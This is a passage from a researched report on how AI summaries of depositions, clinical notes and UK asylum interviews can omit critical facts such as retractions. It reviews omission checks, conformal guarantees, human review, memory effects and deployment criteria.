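A model extracts the claims into a ledger, links them, gives each one a status and writes the summary from the ledger instead of the transcript. A final check compares the summary with the ledger. If each of these five steps handled retractions correctly 95% of the time, independently, only 77% of retractions would get through all five. A ledger may therefore be no safer than asking a strong model for a summary directly, and an office should try both on the same planted retractions. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for testimony. The ledger has a clear advantage when a retraction goes missing, because a person can see at which step it disappeared.

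### How each step can fail

Extraction fails mainly by leaving claims out. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, compared models that split text into claims. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.707 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false claims, while two stronger models scored 0.895 and 0.915. The small model's precision was 0.889, and together its two scores imply that it found only about 59% of the claims. If extraction misses the retraction, later steps that work only from the ledger can't restore it.

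Page references can also be wrong. The closest published equivalent of this pipeline, built by Guan (2026) in *Attributable by Construction*, summarises groups of news articles. The model copies the words that support each claim, and ordinary software finds them in the source, because models are unreliable at counting positions. The software discards any claim whose quotation it can't match, but it can match a quotation to the wrong passage, for example if the witness says "I couldn't swear to that" about the time on page 130 and about the man on page 211.

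Linking is difficult because a transcript with 1,500 claims has more than 1.1 million pairs. Guan's software looks for contradictions only between claims that have similar wording or share a name or number. The retraction shares none of these with the identification unless the extraction step has replaced "that" with a full description. Even then, the software may not class her doubt as a contradiction. For each passage where the witness hedges or changes an answer, an office could instead have the model name the earlier claim it affects.

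Rules for assigning a status can hide one side of the change. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a memory for AI agents in which a model proposes facts and fixed rules decide which are current. On artificial coding conversations kept back for testing, their fuller version answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 83% for the same model given the whole history. But three of its rules would cause trouble in a deposition:

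- A new value from an equally trusted source replaces the old one. If the summariser sees only current values, it will write the withdrawal-only summary.
- Documents rank below what the user says, and the system never retrieves a lower-ranked value that conflicts with a higher one. If the witness counted as the user and her errata sheet as a document, her correction would never reach the summary.
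- The system keeps a claim only if its value appears in the text, and this check doesn't filter out denials. "I can't say it was Mr Reyes" contains the name, so the software could record the retraction as a third mention of the identification.

*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) proposes five statuses for claims: proposed, accepted, contested, retracted and superseded. Contested claims can still be retrieved, while retracted ones stay only in the audit record. "Contested" would be the safer label for the identification. A deposition ledger needs its own rule that no status hides an earlier answer on a disputed point, especially since a ledger that could hold only one current state did badly in the dialogue experiments described earlier.

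Guan's system ends every sentence it writes with markers that link to exact passages in the source. This cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4. But the markers cover only what the summary includes. The system chooses that content partly by how often the sources repeat a claim, which favours the identification over the retraction, so critical entries should bypass that selection. The system also deletes sentences that it can't verify from the passages they cite. A sentence about the witness's doubt that cites only page 211 might be deleted, because "I couldn't swear to that" doesn't establish whom she meant, so the sentence has to cite page 42 as well.

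The final check asks a closed question about each critical entry and each link. The similar fact-by-fact pipeline described earlier caught only about 40% of critical omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a different check, which alters one fact in the source and measures how much the summary depends on it. The test used 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted facts from meetings. After adjustment for harmless rewording, the check separated covered from omitted facts with a score of only 0.59 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

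### Learning importance from past summaries

A check can also work without a ledger if software can predict which source sentences matter. Hospitals have many summaries written by clinicians before language models came into wide use, which show what the clinicians chose to include. For OmitEHR, published in November 2026, Lin and Welch took 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences. They used GPT-5-mini to label each sentence as stated directly in the clinician's summary of the stay (5.9%), reflected indirectly (30.5%) or left out (63.5%). They counted the first two kinds as salient and trained a comparatively small model to recognise them.

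To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and the software reports those it doesn't cover as possible omissions. In the test, about 25 of every 100 sentences were not covered.

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten candidates per summary from a full LLM pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. They did not know which method had produced which candidates.

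| | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |
| Cost per summary, using GPT-5-mini throughout | $0.03 | $0.16 |
| Cost per summary, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout | $0.13 | $0.87 |

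OmitEHR took 18 to 20 seconds to check a summary, and the full pipeline took 28 to 33 seconds. The pipeline that the clinicians reviewed used a mix of the two language models and cost about $0.26 per summary, roughly twice as much as OmitEHR. Labelling the 5,000 admissions added a one-time cost of $678.

The review is good evidence that OmitEHR finds real omissions, although the exact counts are less certain. The candidates were sentences, so one missing fact could count twice if two sentences reported it. The clinicians also read model-written background notes on each candidate, and the review included no decoys to test how often they would confirm something unimportant.

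### Rare facts in a learned ranking

Lin and Welch measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many omissions the software failed to report. The clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to measure that. The paper also gives no separate results for rare kinds of fact, and there are reasons to expect worse performance on them.

The salience model is also trained for the average case. It minimises an average log loss, with extra weight on salient sentences, and learns from what clinicians usually include. If clinicians mention pending test results in only 35% of summaries, training favours ranking those results below facts that they nearly always mention, even when the next treatment depends on a pending result. Such ranking errors would barely change the overall scores. The 750 test admissions contained about 164,000 salient sentences. If 1%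 of the admissions had one rare decisive sentence each and the model ranked all of those last, the share of salient sentences it found would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points.

The limit of 100 sentences also excludes many salient ones. Test admissions averaged about 219 salient sentences each, and the top 100 contained 52% of them on average. The top 400 contained 92%, but checking them would take roughly four times as much work. When Lin and Welch trained and tested a model only on facts that clinicians had stated directly, its top 100 contained 79% of those facts.

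A vague retraction such as "I couldn't swear to that" would be especially hard to catch because it looks unimportant by itself. Letting the model consider the rest of the admission raised its ranking score only from 0.825 to 0.828, which suggests that it relied mostly on each sentence's own wording and position. A law office would be safer checking the top-ranked sentences and also every passage that matches its list of critical facts, whatever the passage's rank.

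### A guarantee for important sentences

Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to set a threshold, so that new cases meet a target with a stated probability, however good or bad the underlying model is. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to summaries made of sentences copied from the source. The user chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the share of documents whose summaries may keep less than that.

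1. A model gives every sentence an importance score between 0 and 1.
2. Someone marks the important sentences in n past documents, which form the calibration set.
3. For each of these documents, software finds the highest threshold that would still keep a share β of the important sentences.
4. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position α(n + 1), rounded down.
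5. The summary of a new document consists of every sentence that scores at least that much.

The result is a guarantee:

probability that the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences ≥ 1 − α

The check requires new documents to come from the same mix as the calibration documents. It still works when the importance scores are poor, but the summaries are longer.

### A small calibration by hand

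Suppose that a past transcript has five important sentences, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.17. With β at 80%, the summary must keep four of them, so the highest usable threshold is 0.52. The office does the same for eight other transcripts and sorts the nine results:

0.29, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78

With α at 20%, the position is 0.20 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is 0.36. A new transcript fails only if its highest usable threshold is below 0.36, which makes it the lowest or second lowest of the ten. If all ten come from the same mix, each position is equally likely, so the chance of failure is 2 in 10.

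The sentence that scored 0.17 could be the retraction. With β at 80%, a summary can drop it and still count as a success, because the method treats all important sentences alike. Setting β to 100% would lower that transcript's usable threshold from 0.52 to 0.17. Alternatively, the office could mark only critical facts as important and require the summary to keep all of them.

These summaries are longer than most. With α at 20%, β at 80% and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kuwahara and colleagues removed 49% of the sentences from customer service conversations, 37% from company earnings calls and 14% from conversations between doctors and patients. Removing 49% of a 250-page deposition would leave about 128 pages. Kuwahara and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the extracts as shorter prose. On earnings calls, the rewritten extracts kept enough of the important content far more often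 than summaries of about the same length that a model was asked to write directly. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewriting, though.

### A guarantee for the check

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the summariser write freely and applies the guarantee to the check instead. The software scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to lack it, then shows the reader the sentences that pass a threshold on both scores. In the main experiments, the check was guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to leave at most 15% of a document's omissions unshown on average. In tests on five datasets, it left between 2.0% and 10.4% unshown.

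The software has to calibrate the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold and then added a second one without recalibrating, the share of omissions that were not shown rose to between 19% and 50%. An office that adds its own filter to reduce the number of flags could invalidate the guarantee in the same way.

The check showed readers 29% of the sentences in doctor–patient conversations, but 62% to 72% on the three datasets with the longest documents. It still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of those long documents, because the guarantee limits the average share of omissions missed, not the chance of missing any. The guarantee also depends on who labels the omissions. GPT-5 labeled them for calibration, but by one clinician's labels on 15 conversations, the check missed 21% of omissions, above the 15% target.

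### How a 1% group can fail every time

Both guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all documents, not within each kind of document. With α at 5%, Kuwahara's method may fail on an average of 500 transcripts in 10,000. If 100 of the 10,000 contain a retraction, the method can fail on all 100 and still meet the guarantee, as long as it fails on no more than 400 of the others.

This could easily happen. A random calibration set of 100 transcripts will contain about one with a retraction. At α = 5%, the software uses the fifth-lowest threshold, so if that retraction is worded vaguely enough to give its transcript the lowest threshold, the method still misses the retraction.

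In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind in forecasts for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts gave ranges that should have contained patients' later measurements 90% or 95% of the time. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and target, a standard calibration method met the target overall but fell short for the high-risk group. In one cohort, with a 90% target and calibration on everyone together, the ranges were right for only 83% of patients with the most severe symptoms.

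Zhong and colleagues also give a limit on how far a large population's calibration can fall short for a group that makes up a share π of it:

shortfall ≤ α(1 − π)/π

With α at 5%, a group that makes up 10% of the population can fall short by at most 45 percentage points. For a 1% group, the formula gives 495 points, which sets no limit. A group can fail completely if its share of the population is α or less.

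Weighting failures by harm, which Bedi and colleagues note their method could do, doesn't solve this by itself. If a missed retraction counted as 1 and an ordinary miss as 0.02, a group that made up 1% of cases and failed every time would add only 0.01 to the average loss. The office would have to set the target below 0.01 to rule out such a failure.

### Calibrating on retractions alone

The usual remedy is to calibrate separately within each group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof that the guarantee then holds for each group, provided that new members of the group come from the same mix as its calibration cases. At α = 5%, with fewer than 19 retraction transcripts, the position α(n + 1) is below 1, and the only summary that meets the guarantee is the whole transcript. If 1% of transcripts contain a retraction, an office would have to read about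 1,900 to find 19. Planted retractions are quicker to obtain, but if they are easier to recognise than real ones, the threshold will be too high.

Nineteen is also a bare minimum, because the 5% failure rate is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. About 38% of sets of 19 would give a threshold with a true failure rate above 5%, and 13.5% would give one above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the office needs at least 59 retractions, the same number as for a clean test. Bedi and colleagues' method offers this stronger assurance and also needs at least 19 documents, but for a target of 15%.

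Calibrating on a small group makes the summaries longer. With 19 cases, the threshold is the lowest of the 19, so a single very vague retraction sets it for every transcript in the group. If the general threshold keeps 40% of a transcript and the lower one keeps 85%, a 250-page deposition shrinks to 212 pages instead of 100. Similarly, the check that Bedi and colleagues tested showed readers about 34 sentences per doctor–patient conversation after calibration on 25 documents, and about 17 after calibration on 75. Zhong and colleagues restored the 90% rate for the patients with the most severe symptoms by combining group calibration with two other corrections, but the ranges became about twice as wide.

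The software must also know which group a transcript belongs to before it can choose the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that group guarantees require the groups to be specified in advance, and that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the method to any finite collection of groups, but the office still has to define them. Transcripts that contain a retraction are hard to treat as a group, because the software would have to find the retraction before it could apply that group's threshold.

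An office can avoid this problem by separately scoring how likely each passage is to withdraw an earlier answer. It calibrates a threshold for the score on transcripts with known retractions, then applies that threshold to every transcript. The guarantee covers new transcripts that contain similar retractions, and the software doesn't have to sort transcripts into groups. However, the method also selects extra passages from the other 99% of transcripts. If the threshold selects 2% of each transcript, a person or a model has about five pages to read from a 250-page deposition.

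### Scores learned from examples

A better importance score gives the same guarantee with a shorter summary. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) extends the 2025 method by replacing the written description of what is important with labelled examples. Their method scores each sentence four times, choosing the examples in a different way each time, and averages the results.

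Averaging helps when the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose one scorer gives the retraction 0.2 and the identification 0.9, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.3. Keeping both sentences requires a threshold no higher than 0.2 with the first scorer or 0.3 with the second. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the threshold can rise to 0.5 and exclude more unimportant text. If both scorers had rated the retraction lowest, averaging would not have allowed a higher threshold than the better scorer alone.

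With one fixed set-up, this method ranked sentences better than prompts written for each task on all seven datasets tested, including contracts and medical texts. It cut the text kept by up to about half at the same guaranteed level, and its actual success rate stayed within one percentage point of the target. It needs 150 to 440 labelled examples, and four model calls per document instead of one.

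The extension doesn't fix the problem with small groups because its guarantee is still marginal, and the paper recommends group calibration where that matters. It also warns that the method may struggle when important sentences are very sparse. If 1% of transcripts contain a retraction, a random pool of 50 example transcripts for the scorers has a 61% chance of containing none. For the contracts, the researchers set aside 20 examples for each of 17 types of question. An office could treat "withdrawn or changed answer" as its own type and collect 20 examples, separate from the retractions it needs for calibration.

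## Human review and the decision to deploy

Automatic checks still miss omissions, so offices usually rely on whoever reads the summary to catch them. But a lawyer can discover that the summary leaves out page 211 only by reading the transcript or remembering it.

### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

*From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that human review works only if reviewers can find the errors and actually do the review. The published evidence on AI-written clinical notes does not show that either condition is met, because studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload.

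In 2025, Biro and colleagues audited two scribes and, in a separate experiment, had physicians review text with planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. People may therefore not share the LLM judges' weakness on omissions, but that doesn't make human review safe, because both rates could be low. In an office with 20 lost retractions, physicians who caught 90% of both kinds of error would miss 2, while physicians who caught 30% of both would miss 14.

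The effort reviewers put in also varies widely. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes interviews with social workers in 17 local authorities who use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings. Some spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. They had caught serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts, but a social worker can see an invented statement on the page and question it, unlike an omitted fact. Parker wants authorities to reserve part of the time saved for checking, since managers may otherwise fill it with more cases.

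### When the summary changes the reader's memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, posted in September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested whether a reviewer who knows the source is better protected. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the work in detail. The researchers used two 25-second animated clips of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips differ only in that one shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words.

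Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers had classed as central, and each contained 7 to 21 mistakes. Gemini and ChatGPT omitted central details about equally often, but Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that critical inaccuracies appeared in all of Gemini's summaries and 30% of ChatGPT's.

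In the memory experiment, participants watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it, and then answered questions about the video from memory. Of those whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% identified it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. The second figure is no better than guessing between two options. Participants did remember the scene in general, since 96.6% knew whether it was day or night. Telling them who had written the summary made little difference. Misled readers were right 46.3% of the time if they believed an AI had written it and 43.4% if they believed a person had, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

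The collision result shows that a long, fluent account can omit the main event without reading as if anything were missing, and this applies to summaries of transcripts too. The result is weak evidence of how often a model will drop a retraction from a transcript, because a model has to recognise a collision from moving images, while a transcript puts the event into words. Asking for 300 words about 25 seconds of video may also have encouraged padding.

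The memory result is closer to an office's situation because the participants read text. But the researchers made the summaries misleading by swapping one sign for the other, so they tested a false statement, not an omission. Nobody has shown that a lawyer who once read page 211 will forget it after reading a summary that omits it. The researchers also measured the 38.8-point gap between wrong and correct summaries, and the correct ones may have helped people who had forgotten the sign. Unlike a lawyer, who can reopen the transcript, participants could not replay the video. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the team next plans to study real footage, such as police recordings, which would show whether the effect holds for richer scenes and longer documents.

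For now, the result is a good reason to have reviewers compare the summary with the transcript rather than with their memory of it. The people most at risk are those who attended an interview or read its transcript some days earlier and use the summary as a refresher.

### The UK's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, built an Asylum Case Summarisation tool that condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, for the official who will decide the claim. If a claimant gives the wrong year for an arrest and corrects it an hour later, a summary that reports only the first answer could make the claimant appear to contradict other evidence.

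The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots held in 2024. Officials with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving that implies a normal review time of about 72 minutes. Technical specialists read every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

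In a survey of users, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure matches 6 of the 26 respondents, so even if they were typical, the true share could be between about 9% and 44%. Only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some complained that it had no references to the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

The government defends the tool by pointing to its limited role. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) announced that the tool had become operational on 27 April and stressed that it can't decide a claim. Officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and the ministry regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. In the pilot, sampled decisions made with the tool were about as good as those made without it, and checkers traced none of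 the faults to the tool. Norris had said in an answer a week earlier that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods. With tens of thousands of people waiting for a decision, saving 23 minutes a case benefits claimants as well as the ministry.

Critics object first to the secrecy. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) complain that applicants don't learn that officials use AI in their cases and can't see or correct the summaries. The ministry has also refused to release the prompt and has not published the equality impact assessments it says it has completed. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers, in an opinion for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, concluded that aspects of the practice are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it. The barristers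 were arguing for one side, and no court has adopted their opinion. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove makes the objection closest to omissions. She argues in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that a human in the loop may still be relying on a faulty summary.

Alsherif and Deen write that officials need not verify the tool's output against the source, while the minister says they must read everything. Both can be true, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. An omission does much less damage if officials read the whole transcript carefully. But the more of the 23 minutes saved that comes from skimming, the weaker this safeguard is, and the evaluation doesn't include a breakdown of the time saved.

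An independent inspection gives some reason to doubt that the rule alone will be enough. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that 84% of 252 surveyed decision-makers thought senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. Staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. Senior caseworkers check the work of technical specialists, the same kind of staff who vetted the pilot's summaries, and only 38% of their checks on decisions had a satisfactory result. The inspection ended before the tool's launch, and only six of those surveyed had used it, so these findings concern the setting, not the summaries.

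Specialists also made the pilot safer than using the tool by itself, because they removed the worst 9% of summaries before officials saw them. The findings on decision quality and confidence therefore apply only to the remaining summaries. When a member of Parliament asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries from officials after launch, the minister did not mention any such vetting, but said that arrangements for continuing evaluation and feedback were "being set out".

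None of the 11 officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much summaries influence them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of consumers choosing between products, found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such.

A decision to deploy would have needed several figures that neither the evaluation nor the minister's answers provide:

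- the number of summaries the specialists read, and how many of the 9% had left something out
- how many of those faults could have changed a decision
- the number of faults the specialists overlooked, which would require a second, independent reading
- fault rates by nationality, language, length of interview and type of claim, whose absence Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also criticises
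- how often officials working at normal speed noticed an omission
- the number of decisions in the quality sample, without which "similar" could conceal a large difference
- how often officials without the tool overlook the same facts.

Fault rates for the model now in use would also be needed. Alsherif and Deen identify it as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model might well omit less, but each change of model or prompt makes the old results less informative.

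After the Open Rights Group published a further report, *Automated Discrimination*, the ministry replied that it regularly evaluates its tools and plans to publish updated results. This account comes from UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a story in The Guardian.

### A worked decision

Suppose a legal office summarises 20,000 transcripts a year. One in 100 contains a retraction, and the summariser omits 10% of those retractions. The office runs the best automatic check from the clinical benchmark, where it caught about 37% of omissions.

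retractions lost by the summariser = 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 20

retractions still lost after the check = 20 × (1 − 0.37) = 12.6, or about 13

The second figure is uncertain because nobody has tested that check on depositions. It caught 59% of critical omissions on the benchmark, which would leave 8 retractions lost, and 32% of omissions in real scribe notes after recalibration, which would leave 14. The result also depends on what reviewers do with the flags. If they find the missing passage in four out of five flagged transcripts, a check that catches 37% leaves 14 retractions lost instead of 13.

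The office can weigh this against the time saved. At 23 minutes a transcript, as in the asylum pilot, it would save about 7,700 hours a year. The check would wrongly flag about 6% of the other summaries, or 1,240. Reading every flagged transcript in full, at 72 minutes each, would take about 1,500 hours. That leaves a net saving of 6,200 hours, or roughly 490 for each retraction lost. This may be a good trade-off if the summaries only help lawyers decide which transcript to open first, but it is a very bad one if a missing sentence could cause somebody to lose a case or be sent back to a dangerous country.

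The summariser should be compared with the office's present practice, in which lawyers also miss retractions. If hurried lawyers reading whole transcripts overlook 5% of retractions, the office already loses 10 a year and the summariser adds about 3. If they overlook 1%, it adds about 11. The office can measure this rate by giving some lawyers the planted transcripts without a summary and others the same transcripts with one, and allowing both groups only their usual time. Some of the summaries should omit the retraction, so that the test also measures how often reviewers catch an omission.

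### Acceptance criteria by group

A limit is easier to set as a number of cases than as a percentage. Suppose the partners decide they can tolerate two lost retractions a year. With 200 retractions a year and a check that catches 37% of the lost ones, the summariser may lose at most 2 / (200 × 0.63), or 1.6%. The other limits in the table are also choices, which another office might make differently. The last column gives the smallest test that could show, with 95% confidence, that the summariser meets each limit.

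| Group | Limit | Smallest test, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a retraction | Fewer than 1.6% of summaries omit it or fail to link it to the earlier answer | 188 transcripts |
| Transcripts without a retraction | Fewer than 0.1% of summaries report one | 2,995 transcripts |
| Transcripts with another type of critical fact, tested type by type | Fewer than 5% of summaries omit it | 59 transcripts per type |
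| Testimony given through an interpreter | The same limits, tested separately | The same numbers again |

The limit on invented retractions has to be very strict because ordinary transcripts outnumber those with retractions by 99 to 1. An error rate of 1% would produce 198 false retractions a year, ten times the number of real ones that the summariser loses. At 0.1% there would still be about 20. An office that can't test 3,000 ordinary transcripts can instead have someone open the cited page whenever a summary reports a retraction, which takes a few minutes each.

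The summariser in the example, which loses 10% of retractions, would fail the first test almost at once. A good summariser could also fail, because the test allows no failures, so the office may prefer a longer test that allows one or two. The office should not let a good average make up for a failure in one group.

### What to sample after launch

Random sampling is a poor way to detect rare omissions. Asylum units routinely sample 2% of decisions. If the legal office sampled its summaries at the same rate, it would read 400 a year, and in about three years out of four the sample would contain none of the 13 that omitted a retraction. A feedback inbox won't solve this, since readers can report an omission only if they notice it.

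The office will learn more by searching all 20,000 transcripts for changed answers and comparing each one with the summary, which is about 200 comparisons a year. It still needs the random sample so that reviewers can read those transcripts in full and find changed answers that the search missed. For each omission, the reviewer should record how much harm it could have done. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

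The office should also decide in advance when it would stop using the summariser. A summariser with a true loss rate of 1.6% will lose about 3 of 200 retractions in a year, before any check. It would lose 8 or more in fewer than 2% of years, so an eighth loss is a sensible point at which to suspend it, even early in the year. Whenever the supplier changes the model or the office changes the prompt, the office should rerun the planted transcripts before anyone relies on the new summaries.

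### When to require the full transcript

For some decisions, no realistic test would justify relying on a summary. Someone should read the whole transcript when a serious and hard-to-reverse decision, such as a refusal of asylum, depends on the testimony, or when the witness's credibility is in dispute. Someone should also read the whole transcript if it belongs to a group that the office has not tested. If the search or the check finds a possible change of testimony, or an errata sheet arrives, the lawyer should at least read every passage on that point before using the summary.

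The office needs some evidence that people follow a rule of this kind. It can log whether the reader opened the transcript and for how long, and can occasionally ask for the page that supports a decision. If lawyers open one transcript in five, the office is relying on the summaries for the other four, and it should judge the summariser by the limits for that use.

Based on these figures, the office should not use its summaries in place of the transcript. It could still use them to schedule work and find pages, as long as a lawyer reads the testimony before the case depends on it.
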